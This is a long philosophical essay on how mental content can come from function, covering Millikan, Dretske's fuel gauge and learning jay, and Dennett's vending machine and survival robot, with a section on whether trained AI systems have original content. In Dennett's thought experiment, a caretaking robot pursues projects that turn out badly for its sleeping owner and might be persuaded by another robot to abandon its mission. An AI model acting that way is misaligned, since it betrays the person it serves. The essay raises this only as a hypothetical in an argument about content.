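| A bee's dance | The dance-producing mechanism | Yes, and no mind lent it |
| A person's belief about democracy | Evolved capacities for forming concepts and beliefs | Yes, and it is a standard case of original content |
| A clamp made to order | The maker's intention | No |
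| A map drawn to order | The maker's intention | Yes, borrowed from the maker and readers |

The table follows Millikan's view. Searle would reject the entry for the bee if nothing in the dance or the bee could become conscious.

Derived functions trace back to something that has no content. The clamp gets its function from an intention, and the intention gets its function from evolved capacities. Those capacities have direct functions because they helped people in earlier generations survive and have children. If content can come from function, then borrowed content ultimately comes from natural selection, and there is no need for a first thought that nobody interprets.

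### Whether derived functions are really functions

The philosopher Beth Preston argued in 1998 that derived functions are too different from direct ones for one account to cover both. As Capraru reports, she pointed out that the selection behind a derived function need not have any of the characteristic features of the selection behind a direct one. The pigment mechanism exists because earlier versions of it did better than their rivals over many generations, whereas the cabinetmaker may have thought of only one design.

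In *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, Preston observes that theorists explain the functions of organs without appealing to anyone's intentions, but usually assume that artefacts need intentions to have functions. In her own account, artefacts get their functions from a cultural process that resembles natural selection. Capraru reports the objection that this account leaves a new kind of artefact, such as the new clamp, without any function.

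Millikan replied in 1999 and repeats the reply in *Biofunctions*. She says that the terms "adapted" and "derived" add nothing to her definition of a proper function and only make it easier to talk about what relational functions require on a particular occasion. The clamp's case did involve selection, but among our ancestors rather than among clamps, and it favoured those who could form intentions and carry them out.

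This reply is convincing for the chameleon, because the mechanism does on the towel what its ancestors did on leaves and branches. It is less convincing for the clamp, because the capacity to form and carry out intentions is so general that its history doesn't single out any particular product. Almost everything about the clamp's function comes from the content of the cabinetmaker's intention. Millikan can say that the intention has this content because of its own function, but then Millikan's reply depends heavily on her account of how intentions get such specific functions.

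Justin Garson, another philosopher of biology, thinks Millikan's theory is needlessly indirect. He and David Papineau defend a broader theory, on which a thing can acquire a function by persisting, without any copying. If some connections in a brain outlast others because of what they do, then doing that is their function. In a passage that Roloff quotes, Garson concedes that derived functions would also give the right results for such connections. But he finds it inelegant to deny functions to things that are not copies and then give them lesser functions.

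Roloff answers that relational functions are already part of the theory. Some mechanisms exist because they produced a certain match or correspondence, whether or not theorists have named it, and once we accept this, adapted and derived functions follow. Garson's own theory would need them too, because some things persist by producing a relation to something else. I think Roloff has the better argument, because Garson shows at most that copying is not the only way to acquire a direct function.

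Garson also thinks that derived functions can't explain much beyond the kind of content bee dances have. Bees can vary the angle, speed, time and place of a dance, but no such variation will produce a dance about communism. Roloff replies that this limit belongs to bees' dances and not to derived functions in general. If people have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they encounter, then communism is as good an adaptor as nectar. This reply is correct, but it depends on our having such a mechanism, which Roloff claims is only plausible. Much of what the theory implies about human thought depends on whether we have one and what exactly it was selected for, which are questions for psychology.

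One of Garson and Papineau's examples tests the third condition of Roloff's definition. Normally, when an action leads to something rewarding, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that produced the action. Nicotine triggers dopamine whether or not the body has gained anything, so it strengthens the connections that led to smoking. Garson and Papineau argue that these connections have the function of making the smoker seek nicotine, and that Millikan cannot agree, because the drug has short-circuited the normal process of learning. Roloff replies that Millikan can agree, because the dopamine strengthens connections in the usual way and only its source is unusual, so the process still approximates to a Normal explanation. The reply is consistent with the definition, but it shows how permissive the definition is, because if this process is close enough to normal learning,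 it is hard to say what would not be.

Capraru makes the complaint about unity more precise. Suppose the pigment mechanism has the function of hiding the chameleon, and normally does so by producing matching patterns. Adding that the present pattern has no function would be strange but not contradictory. Capraru concludes that Millikan's theory has a separate clause for derived functions and does not explain what makes them functions in the same sense as direct ones. Roloff replies that both depend on the same history of selection, and sees no reason to want a single kind of function that covers both selected and unselected things.

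Capraru is right that there is no contradiction. Saying that the skin has a function, and not only the mechanism, takes a further decision, but little depends on it. If the skin turns green on a brown branch and a hawk catches the chameleon, something has gone wrong by the standard of what the mechanism is for, whether or not we also say that the skin has failed. A theory of content needs such a standard, and the mechanism's history provides one.

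Capraru's other example is a pen, which, unlike a chameleon's skin, matches nothing in particular when it leaves the factory. But for artefacts, the relation that recurs is between what people intend and what they bring about. On Capraru's own theory, which uses the same relation, intentions set a standard for their products because our ancestors normally survived by fulfilling their intentions.

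### A double with no history

Millikan's theory also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. She asks us to imagine that scattered molecules come together by cosmic accident to form an exact double of you. On her theory, what looks like the double's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and its scratching an itch has no function either. It follows that the double's apparent intentions have no functions, and that a clamp it made would not be for anything.

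Millikan answers that she is offering a theory of what functions are, as chemists offer a theory of what water is, and not a description of how people use the word "function". People who speak perfect English can mistake fool's gold for gold, and they could also mistake the double's heart for something with a function. This is a fair answer to someone who merely finds the result surprising, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the double could ask for a glass of water and mean it, because the double differs from you only in its past, whereas fool's gold is made of different material from gold.

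### Whether a person's purposes are only biological

Millikan does not think human purposes are a special kind. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, she holds that becoming aware of a purpose does not change it. People like sweet food for a good evolutionary reason, and learning that reason does not change their liking for it.

*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) defends the opposite view. It accepts that intentions, and the neural mechanisms behind them, plausibly have proper functions, but it denies that intentions are purposeful only because of those functions. The argument relies on biologists' distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation of why a robin sings mentions its hormones and the length of the day, while an ultimate explanation mentions how singing helped earlier robins find mates. The essay holds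 that a person's intentions are purposeful in the proximate way and their neural basis in the ultimate way, so the intentions do not reduce to their neural basis.

A woman who intends never to have children is a hard case for Millikan. Her intention has the function of keeping her childless, while the capacities that produced it exist because they helped her ancestors have children. Millikan can describe this as another conflict between functions. But the woman would probably say that only one of these purposes is hers, and the history of her capacities does not explain why. An explanation would have to mention her reasons and plans for her life.

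This is a good reason to think that proper functions do not fully explain what it is to act for a purpose, but it does not show that the woman's intention gets its content from something else. Someone could accept that her reasons make the purpose hers and still accept Millikan's explanation of why the intention is about having no children.

### What designers pass on to an AI system

Suppose that a company builds a system to answer questions. By Roloff's definition, answering questions is a derived proper function of the system, as holding boards is of the clamp, and it remains so if the answers are useless. But this does not show that the system has any content. The clamp has a function too, and it is not about anything. On Millikan's theory, content also requires something that produces states according to a rule and something that uses them, like the dancing bee and the bees that follow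 her. Whether an AI system has parts that work in this way depends on its internal organisation. (The words in its answers raise a separate question, because Millikan thinks that words have functions of their own, which they acquire as speakers copy them.)

The fact that a system's functions come from its makers also does not show that any content it has must be borrowed. On Millikan's theory, human beliefs have original content even though their functions derive from something else. Dennett argues similarly about a robot that someone builds to keep himself alive.

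It also does not follow that the system's content is original. If an engineer decides that a red light on the machine will mean that a door is open, it means that because of the engineer's decision. Training is more like the otter pup's learning. The engineers intend the procedure to produce whatever inner states help the system predict text, and the text serves as the adaptor. One of the resulting states might have the job of keeping track of which character in a story is speaking. No engineer needs to have intended that state, just as sea urchins need not have played any part in the evolution of the pup's ability to learn from its mother.

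The system still differs from the pup because its training procedure gets its function from the engineers' intentions, which already have content, whereas the pup's learning mechanism gets its function from natural selection. A follower of Searle could therefore say that the system borrows its content indirectly. But the engineers intend only to produce states that help with prediction. Their intention is not about who is speaking in a story, so it is hard to see how the state could borrow that content from it.

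## A fuel gauge and a learning animal: Dretske's assigned and natural functions

An engineer can decide that a red light on a machine will mean that a door is open, but nobody decides what an otter pup's inner states are for. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this difference, most fully in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Millikan starts with what uses a state, whereas Dretske starts with indication, the relation between a state and whatever it reliably goes with. Indication alone cannot account for error, so Dretske added function. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how something else stands. By that definition, a tachometer represents how fast an engine is turning, a doorbell represents whether someone is pressing the button, and a nerve cell may represent an edge in front of the eye.

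### Three kinds of representational system

The 1988 book sorts these systems into three kinds, according to how much people contribute.

A woman describing a road accident puts a matchbox on the café table for her car and a lighter for the lorry, then moves them to show what happened. The matchbox is connected to the car only through her, so if she misremembers where the car was, nothing will correct the matchbox's position. Dretske's Type I systems consist of symbols like these, whose power to indicate anything comes entirely from people. *The Nature of Consciousness* lists maps and codes as further examples.

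Type II systems are instruments. A fuel gauge's needle moves with the fuel level whether or not anyone is looking, so its power to indicate doesn't come from people. But the needle's position varies with many things at once, and people choose which of them it is supposed to show. Dretske calls this job an assigned indicator function.

Type III systems are natural. An animal's brain has states that vary with things around the animal, as a gauge's needle varies with the fuel level. Some of these states have the job of indicating one of those things, though no one assigned it to them, and this job is a natural indicator function. If such functions exist, some states have content that isn't borrowed from anyone.

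### Water in the tank

A fuel gauge indicates several things at once, and the job people give it settles which of them it represents. In a car with a straight-sided petrol tank that holds 60 litres and is 24 centimetres deep, a float rises and falls with the liquid, and a circuit converts the float's height into the position of a needle on the dashboard. The empty tank weighs 8 kilograms, and a litre of petrol weighs about 0.75 kilograms. When the needle points to half, the tank holds 30 litres of petrol, the float is 12 centimetres from the bottom, and the tank and its contents weigh 30.5 kilograms. As long as people put only petrol in the tank, the needle indicates all three facts, because it would not point to half unless each were true.

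Then a careless mechanic drains the tank and pours in 30 litres of water. The needle points to half again. (The float would ride slightly higher in water, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Whether the reading is true depends on what the needle is for:

| If the needle's job is to indicate | "Half" means | What is in fact so | The reading is |
|---|---|---|---|
| the height of the float | 12 cm | 12 cm | true |
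| the amount of liquid | 30 litres | 30 litres | true |
| the amount of petrol | 30 litres | 0 litres | false |
| the weight of the tank | 30.5 kg | 38 kg | false |

Nothing inside the gauge favours one row over another. Drivers want to know about petrol because their engines burn it, so the makers give the needle the job of indicating petrol, and that job makes the reading false. In a boat's drinking-water tank, the same device would give a correct reading.

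But people cannot give the needle any job they like. If they declared that it now stood for tyre pressure, it would become a symbol like the matchbox, with no connection of its own to what it stood for.

In 1984, Dretske distinguished what a representation is about from what it represents that thing as being. A photograph of a distant black horse may show only a blurry spot. It is still a picture of a black horse, but it does not represent the horse as a black horse. Similarly, a fuel gauge is about a particular tank and represents it as half full. Dretske thought there would be no real dispute about either point, since the gauge's construction and the laws that govern it reveal both. The construction does show which tank the gauge is about, because the circuit runs from that tank, but it cannot show whether the needle means *half full of petrol* or *half full of liquid*, which matters when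 the tank contains water.

### How learning gives a state a job

A natural function must come from something that has no purposes, unlike the drivers and makers who give the gauge its function. Dretske proposes learning. Stich (1990) discusses one of Dretske's examples in *Building Belief*. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the plants they feed on, so a bird that eats one finds it foul and soon learns to leave monarchs alone.

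Consider a young jay in a region where monarchs are the only orange and black insects. Its brain already has a state C that occurs when the jay sees orange and black wings, and so indicates F, the presence of a monarch. C has no effect yet on what the jay does with insects. The jay learns in these steps:

1. It sees a monarch, which produces C along with many other inner states, such as one that goes with anything fluttering and one that goes with shade.
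2. It eats the monarch and finds it foul.
3. After this has happened once or a few times, C begins to cause M, a movement of turning away.
4. The other states do not come to cause M, because harmless moths also flutter, and the jay has eaten plenty of good beetles in the shade.

The jay's learning connected C with turning away because C was correlated with monarchs and the other states were not. Dretske says that learning has recruited C as a cause of the movement because C indicates monarchs, and that C has therefore acquired the job of indicating them. If an orange leaf later drifts past and the jay turns away, C has failed at this job and misrepresents the leaf as a monarch. This failure does not depend on anyone's purposes, whereas the gauge's failure depended on the driver's.

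The word "because" is essential. Dretske pointed out in 1984 that a picture of a black horse can cover a hole in the wall, but a picture of a white cow would cover it just as well, so what the picture represents has nothing to do with how it covers the hole. Similarly, an injury to the jay's brain might happen to connect C with turning away. The jay would then behave as if it had learned about monarchs, but what C indicated would have played no part in making the connection, so C would not have gained a new function.

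Once learning has recruited C, Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. He borrows from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer. C is a very small map that shows only whether a monarch is present, and the jay steers by it.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, compared this sketch of learning with findings from neuroscience. Physiologists had known for decades that states of the nervous system vary with what is in front of the animal, and that stimulating the right places in the brain or spinal cord produces scratches, blinks and other movements, so there are plausible candidates for C and M. They knew much less about how C and M become connected when an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as the jay does. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which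 a bell comes before meat powder whatever the dog does. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's sketch agreed well with the emerging details.

### Why the content explains the behaviour

Dretske's larger aim was to show that what a state means can help explain what an animal does. This is hard because electrical and chemical events in nerves seem enough to explain every movement. He begins by distinguishing behaviour from movement. If someone lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves, but the rat has not done anything. For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which an inner state causes a movement. Explaining behaviour can then mean explaining what set off the process, or why that state causes that movement rather than another.

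Lockery and Stich illustrate Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. This is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the reason someone wired a thermostat to the door, perhaps to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke. A visitor could not learn that reason from studying the strip and the motor, however closely.

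The triggering cause of the jay's turning away is the sight of orange wings. The structuring cause is that C correlated with monarchs when the jay was learning, which is a fact about what C indicates. So Dretske can accept that nerves produce the movement and still hold that what C indicates explains why the nerves are connected in a way that produces it.

What C indicated last summer does not make the jay's muscles contract today, but it can explain why C now leads to turning away rather than pecking, which is the question Dretske's definition of behaviour emphasises. It is less clear that people want to know this when they ask for someone's reasons. Someone who asks why Fred went to the kitchen usually wants to know what Fred was thinking at the time, and may not care how he came to be the kind of person who acts on such thoughts.

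The metal strip in the thermostat also has the job of indicating something, and this is also why it is part of the circuit. But the engineer wired it in because she believed that it bends with temperature. If a supplier had sent her a strip that did not bend, and she had trusted the label, she would have wired it in the same way. What the strip actually indicates matters only because it usually agrees with what engineers believe about it. The jay's learning does not depend on beliefs about C, so if C had not correlated with monarchs, learning would not have connected it with turning away. This is why, on Dretske's account, the content of the jay's state helps to explain what the jay does, but the content of the strip does not help to explain what the thermostat does.

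Most human beliefs do not arise the way the jay's did. Fred believes that there is one beer left in the fridge because he saw it there this morning, and nothing has rewarded or punished him for acting on that belief. Dretske would have to say that the belief is built out of Fred's general concepts, which have a history like C's, but recruitment does not explain how concepts combine. Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's theory is useful for animal psychology but leaves out necessary features of human mental representation.

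### Recipes for a thinking machine

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske applied similar reasoning to computers. He cited Searle's attack on artificial intelligence with approval, and held that even the most sophisticated computers of the time lacked access to the meanings of the symbols they manipulated, which he considered essential to rational agents. In his view, if a symbol's meaning depends on our purposes, it is irrelevant to what the machine does with the symbol. For instance, a library's computer might send a letter whenever a certain code appears beside a borrower's name. The librarians use the code for overdue books, but if they had used it for books ready to collect and kept the same program, the machine would have sent the same letters to the same people.

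Unlike Searle, Dretske thought he could say what was missing. Dretske (1994) argued in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* that understanding a thought requires knowing how to build one from parts one already understands. Assembling the parts is not enough, since his son once built a television from a kit and learned almost nothing about how television works. The parts must also not contain what one is trying to make, because a recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient does not explain what candy is. So a recipe for thought cannot include anyone's interpretation of the system as having thoughts, because that would explain one mind's content by using another's.

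Dretske allowed a kind of intentionality as an ingredient. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, he thought it was as easy to find as a compass in a hardware store. *Dretske's Compass* sets out the argument. A compass indicates magnetic north. Polar bears may live in that direction, but the compass does not indicate where they live, since the needle would not follow them if they moved. So it matters how we describe what the compass indicates, just as it matters how we describe what someone believes. A person can believe that a man is a dentist without believing that he is the mayor, even if the dentist is the mayor. Dretske concludes that the compass has a kind of original intentionality, because it would point north whatever anyone thought about it.

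This argument uses "original intentionality" in a very weak sense. It would also show that a puddle has original intentionality, because the puddle's freezing indicates a low temperature and not an expensive gas bill, even if the two always occur together. Dretske could agree, since he does not think this kind of intentionality is special. But a compass that indicates north can't be wrong in doing so, and one pulled aside by a nearby magnet doesn't indicate north at all. The compass therefore has no original content in the sense that matters here, and Dretske needs natural functions to explain how a thought can have it.

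A machine that learns might acquire such a function. Dretske wrote in a letter to Dennett that people could in principle make an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was made. The functions engineers build into a robot are only assigned, however well they prepare it for its surroundings. Once the robot has learned from those surroundings, some of its states may have functions of their own.

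The engineers' part in arranging the learning does not obviously change this. A psychologist who trains a rat to press a bar when a light comes on also decides what reward the rat gets and when, but she does not decide which of its inner states will cause the pressing. She may believe that the rat is responding to the light when it is responding to the click of a switch. Learning has then recruited a state that goes with the click, and her belief does not make it a state about the light. She differs in this from the engineer who trusted the label on the metal strip. The state now causes pressing because of what it indicated, though her purposes explain why the rat was in the box. Whether training recruits a neural network's inner states in the same way is partly an empirical question.

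### Instinct and copied circuits

Dretske's view of new machines also applies to new animals. Jerry Fodor objected that a theory based on learning cannot give content to anything innate. Dretske accepted this for beliefs. He told Dennett that he did not think innate concepts or beliefs existed or could exist, because beliefs and desires explain patterns of behaviour that an animal has acquired during its life.

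A frog that snaps at flies from instinct is therefore not acting on a belief. Its inner state may still have a natural indicator function, since Dretske allows that evolution can supply one. But the frog's behaviour does not depend on what the state indicates in the way the jay's does. Frogs with this wiring left more descendants, which explains why so many frogs have it. This particular frog's genes would have produced the wiring even if it had grown up in a tank where the state correlated with nothing, whereas a jay raised in such conditions would have learned nothing about monarchs.

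This is a good reason to think that the jay's reasons are its own in a way that the frog's are not. It is a weaker reason to think that machines cannot have original content as soon as they exist. Suppose a gardening robot learns to avoid ponds by falling into several, and the factory copies its circuits into a thousand new robots without anyone finding out how they work. One of the copied states correlates with water and makes the robot turn back. It does so because the corresponding state in the first robot correlated with water, and no engineer assigned it a function. Genes copy the frog's wiring in much the same way. If evolution can give the frog's state a natural function before the frog has learned anything, copying can give the robot's state one before the robot has left the factory. Dretske could reply that neither state has a natural function, but he would then have to deny that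 an instinctive state can misrepresent anything.

### When the learning period ends

Fodor also thought that Dretske could not say when error becomes possible. In the version of the theory Fodor criticised in the mid-1980s, a state gets its content from what it indicates during a learning period, and can misrepresent only afterwards. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of that period. If a leaf causes the jay's state C on the last day of learning, the leaf helps to fix what C means, but a day later the same response would be a mistake.

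The 1988 account partly answers this by replacing the end of a period with an event. C gets its meaning when the fact that it indicates monarchs begins to explain why the jay turns away. The connection may take several butterflies to form, so this event has no exact time. But a vague boundary need not be arbitrary, since tadpoles differ from frogs even though nobody can say on which day one becomes the other.

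A harder version of the objection remains. Even if no leaf falls while the jay is learning, a falling leaf would have produced C. So C may only ever have indicated *monarch or orange leaf*, in which case the jay is right when it later turns away from a leaf. Dretske can reply, as with the doorbell that only people press, that indication depends on conditions in the animal's actual surroundings, not on everything that could happen somewhere. If there are no orange leaves in the jay's wood during the summer when it learns, C indicates monarchs there.

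Stich found a difficulty in this appeal to surroundings. Another butterfly, the viceroy, has evolved to look like the monarch, and in his example it contains no noxious substance. (Biologists have since found that viceroys can taste bad too, but the argument only needs a harmless mimic.) Imagine a region where monarchs live everywhere, while viceroys are common in the east, rarer towards the west, and absent in the far west. In the far west, C indicates monarchs. In the east, viceroys produce C too, so it indicates *monarch or viceroy*. Stich sees no principled way to say where between the two C stops indicating one thing and starts indicating the other. If a bird in the middle of the region turns away from a rare viceroy, it is unclear whether it has made a mistake.

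Dretske might say that the content is vague in the middle, as the word "tall" is vague for people of medium height. The theory has a worse problem with the birds in the east, whose content is not vague. It implies that they correctly represent *monarch or viceroy* whenever they avoid a viceroy. But viceroys survive by fooling birds into leaving good food alone. The theory implies that viceroys do not fool any bird that learned where viceroys are common, which is where the trick saves the most viceroys.

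### Which of the things that a state indicates

The fuel gauge's needle indicates several things, and people choose which of them it has the function of indicating. Stich doubts that learning can single one out in the same way. He describes a box in which an experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light and also connects a bar to a food dispenser. The rat learns to press the bar when the light comes on, so some state C of the rat now causes the pressing. C indicates that the light is on. It also indicates that the switch is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power supply is working, that pressing the bar will now bring Rat Chow, and that it will bring food. Stich is fairly sure that C's function is not to indicate the power supply, but he cannot choose between several of the others, and Dretske's book does not define "function" precisely enough to help.

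Examples outside contrived boxes also pose problems. Stich's dog Fido hides in the basement when he hears his master fumbling with the lock, because his master beats him when drunk and also fumbles when drunk. Fido's inner state might represent a sound, a fumbling man, a drunk man, a nasty mood or a beating to come.

Dretske replied to Stich in the same symposium. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, judges the reply inadequate but argues that a careful analysis of functions can solve the puzzle without giving up the theory. One way to start such an analysis is to change the experiment and ask whether the rat would still have learned, since C's function is to indicate whatever explains why learning recruited it.

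If the light had come on but the bar had been disconnected, pressing would have brought nothing, so learning would not have recruited C. If the dispenser had held raisins, learning would still have recruited C. By this test, C's job is to indicate that pressing will bring food, not that it will bring Rat Chow. C also does not seem to have the job of indicating the light, though Lockery and Stich describe it as representing the light when they explain Dretske's theory. The light matters only because it went with the food. If the signal had been a buzzer, learning would have recruited a state that went with the buzzer.

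This shortens Stich's list without reducing it to one item. The rat can detect that the bar is connected only by the light, so learning recruited C partly because it goes with the light too. And one can always redescribe food as *something the rat likes* or *something that relieves its hunger*. Someone who wants a single precise content for every state will not be satisfied. Dennett thinks there is no further fact to find in such cases.

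Dretske had already faced a related problem, which Richardson explains using a kind of bacterium that lives in northern seas. Tiny magnets inside the bacterium, called magnetosomes, make it swim towards magnetic north. This takes it down into deeper water, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up into the oxygen and dies. The magnetosomes have worked perfectly if their job is to indicate the direction of local magnetic north, but they have made a fatal error if their job is to indicate where there is less oxygen.

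Dretske answered that the question is open for simple creatures like this but not for more complex ones. Imagine a bacterium that can also detect the stronger light near the surface. Light and magnetism produce the same inner state, which makes it flee. Neither is necessary, so the state's job must be to indicate what both are signs of, the dangerous water. A critic can say that its job is to indicate *light or magnetism*. Dretske replied that an animal that learns can keep adding new signs. If it comes to associate a certain taste with the danger, the list of signs grows but the state's content should remain the same, so the content cannot be the list.

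This argument works only if we already accept that the content stays the same while the animal learns new signs. Dretske relies on the common assumption that what we mean by "cow" does not change when we learn a new way to recognise cows. A critic who thinks that the bacterium's state always meant the list could equally say that its meaning grew with the list. The argument therefore makes it reasonable to prefer *dangerous water*, but it doesn't show that the critic's description is wrong. The argument helps more with the jay. If the jay also learns to recognise monarchs by their flight, it would be strange to say that its state represents *orange wings or slow gliding*, when both are signs of the same foul-tasting insect.

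### Correlation and function

Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function does not produce representation, though some of the ways it fails point towards a better theory. On Dretske's strict definition, C indicates F only if C never occurs without F, given the background conditions. But learning and evolution can favour a state that often occurs without F, if missing an F does enough harm.

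Suppose that a jay living among monarchs and harmless viceroys gains 2 units from eating a harmless butterfly and loses 10 from eating a foul one, and that 30 of every 100 orange butterflies are foul. A jay that ate all 100 would gain 140 units and lose 300, so it does better to eat none. A jay that learns from the results of eating them may well come to turn away whenever C occurs. C then seems to be a warning about foul insects that is false in 70 cases out of 100. But C never indicated foul insects, so learning cannot have recruited it for indicating them.

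Dretske's appeal to the learning period does not help here, because these jays learned among the mimics. The appeal explains how a state can begin to misrepresent when an animal moves to a place with more mimics than where it learned.

Dretske could weaken the definition and say that C indicates F if it makes F more likely. Orange wings make a foul insect more likely, so learning could recruit C because it indicates foul insects. But C also makes harmless orange butterflies more likely, so on the weaker definition it indicates them too, and more often than it indicates foul insects. Correlation therefore gives no reason to prefer *foul* to *harmless* as C's content. The reason to prefer *foul* is that the jay turns away, and turning away benefited it only when the insect was foul.

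This brings Dretske's theory much closer to Millikan's and Papineau's, because the content now depends on when the behaviour succeeds. It also gives the right result about viceroys, since birds in the east now count as fooled, as birds elsewhere do. But indication no longer determines what a state could be about before anything used it, as Dretske intended. His account of recruitment could survive this change. The jay's state would still have acquired its function during the jay's own life, without anyone assigning it, and the state's connection with foul insects, however loose, would still explain why the jay turns away.

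## A vending machine and a survival robot: Dennett's case against original meaning

Dretske thought borrowed content differs from the content of thoughts because a fuel gauge gets its job from people, while a jay's inner state does not. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this difference separates them much less than Dretske thought. The essay grew out of a discussion of Dretske's theory with Jerry Fodor and others, in which Dennett suggested starting with a very simple case of misrepresentation, a vending machine that accepts a slug, or worthless metal disc. Fodor immediately answered that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett, who had thought Fodor agreed with him about such things, concluded that they had found their real disagreement and built his essay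 around the vending machine.

### The machine that moved to Panama

An American soft-drink machine contains a device that tests each coin and enters a state, Q, when it accepts one as a quarter. Dennett calls the device a two-bitser, because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. It sometimes rejects real quarters, and one kind of disc reliably fools it. Engineers could build a device that caught those discs, but better counterfeits would follow, and eventually it would cost the owners less to lose a few drinks than to improve the test.

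Physics alone does not make accepting the discs an error. *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, points out that a vending machine responds to a coin's size, weight and material but not its value. Anything with the right physical properties produces Q. So Q detects quarters, rather than *quarters or matching discs*, only because the people who make, own and use the machine want quarters. Dennett expects Searle, Fodor and Dretske to agree with this.

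Now suppose the machine goes to Panama, where the local coin is the quarter-balboa. A coin dealer assured Dennett that standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which American mints struck from the same metal stock. The holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. The machine still goes into the same physical state for the same objects, but different cases now count as mistakes:

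| What the machine accepts | In the United States | In Panama, after the owner chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| A US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| A quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| A matching disc | Mistake | Mistake |

It is less obvious when the change happens. Dennett adds a counter to the story, which reads 1,435,792 when the machine leaves the United States and goes up by one when the first Panamanian customer buys a drink. He thinks the counter makes no difference, though after ten years of accepting quarters the machine might seem to mistake its first quarter-balboa for a US quarter, out of something like habit. If the franchise holder selected the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly accepts the first one, even if he forgot to reset the counter. But if someone shipped the machine to Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there means nothing. Its state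 will begin to mean *quarter-balboa* once somebody in Panama notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

Selection matters here, as it does for hearts, because it means that what a thing can do explains why it is there. Both machines accept quarter-balboas, but only the selected one is in a Panamanian café for that reason. If it had rejected them, the owner would have chosen another. The machine that came by mistake would be in Panama even if it rejected every quarter-balboa.

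Dennett says he is following Millikan here, but her theory seems to give a different result for the misdirected machine. A made-to-order clamp that falls off a lorry in another country still has the function of holding boards. Similarly, the misdirected machine should still have the function of detecting US quarters, so it makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa. Dennett could concede this without much damage to his argument, which requires only that a new job can change what a state means while everything inside the machine stays the same.

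### Jones and the schmorse

Few philosophers object to this treatment of vending machines, but they disagree with Dennett when he extends it to people. Suppose that Jones looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse. A distant planet, Twin Earth, has no horses but has schmorses, a different kind of animal that looks just like a horse. Only biologists with special equipment can tell the two apart. Someone moves Jones to Twin Earth without his knowledge, and a schmorse trots past his new window. He might falsely believe that he sees a horse, or truly believe that he sees a schmorse.

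Dennett says that Searle, Fodor and Dretske assume there is a fact about which belief Jones has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks Jones is a more sophisticated two-bitser. In his view, once we know how Jones got there, what he can tell apart and what his states are useful for, we know everything relevant. If two descriptions of Jones's belief fit those facts equally well, no further fact makes one of them the true one.

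### A robot for a sleeping owner

Most people feel that Jones is different from a vending machine, so Dennett describes an artefact that is much more like Jones. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed installation in a place with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger. Dennett notes that plants survive in the first way and animals in the second.

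You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will compete with their robots for fuel and water, and will need to work out when cooperating with them is worth the risk. It will also have to monitor its own states and report on them. Dennett thinks such a robot would probably do well in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

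The robot's ultimate goal is to keep you alive, but it derives other goals from its circumstances. It might, for example, spend a century maintaining a dam because the dam supplies it with power. Some of its projects may turn out badly for you. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

Someone who thinks that artefacts have only borrowed content must say that the robot does not really plan or decide anything, and that it has only the as-if intentionality of Searle's thirsty lawn, or whatever you lent it. It is hard to say what you lent it in this case. Suppose that in 2290 one of its states represents the water behind the dam as higher than it is. You wanted to be alive in 2401, but you never had a thought about that dam, so there is no obvious thought of yours from which the state could have got its content. (Dretske would say that the state could have acquired a function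 through the robot's own learning, though Fodor rejected his account of how learning does this.)

### People as survival machines

Dennett then compares the robot with its builder. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot see danger or act on it, but they last longer in bodies that can. A person's body protects genes much as the robot protects the sleeper, and people, like the robot, sometimes pursue goals that do nothing for what they carry. The argument runs:

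1. No artefact has content of its own, however sophisticated it is.
2. People are in effect artefacts, which natural selection designed to preserve genes.
3. So people have no content of their own either.

Anyone who accepts the first premise must either conclude that their own thoughts have only borrowed content, or give up the premise and allow that the robot might have content in the same sense as they do. Dennett mostly takes the first course. He holds that our intentionality derives from natural selection just as the intentionality of books and maps derives from us, and that a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper.

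*Defending Non-Derived Content* finds four different claims in another of Dennett's papers: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and that original intentionality does not exist. It maintains that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also conflict. If there is no distinction between the two kinds, it makes no sense to say that people have only the derived kind. And if people do have only the derived kind, something must supply it.

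### Whether natural selection has content to lend

Dennett answers that natural selection supplies the content of human thoughts. But natural selection has no thoughts. Dennett himself says that it involves no foresight or representation, and that genes could not be more stupid. A written shopping list is about eggs because a shopper thought about eggs. By contrast, nothing in the evolution of the frog was about food before frogs had states that were about food. Ice is hard even though the water it forms from is not, and human thoughts may likewise come from natural selection without borrowing their content from it.

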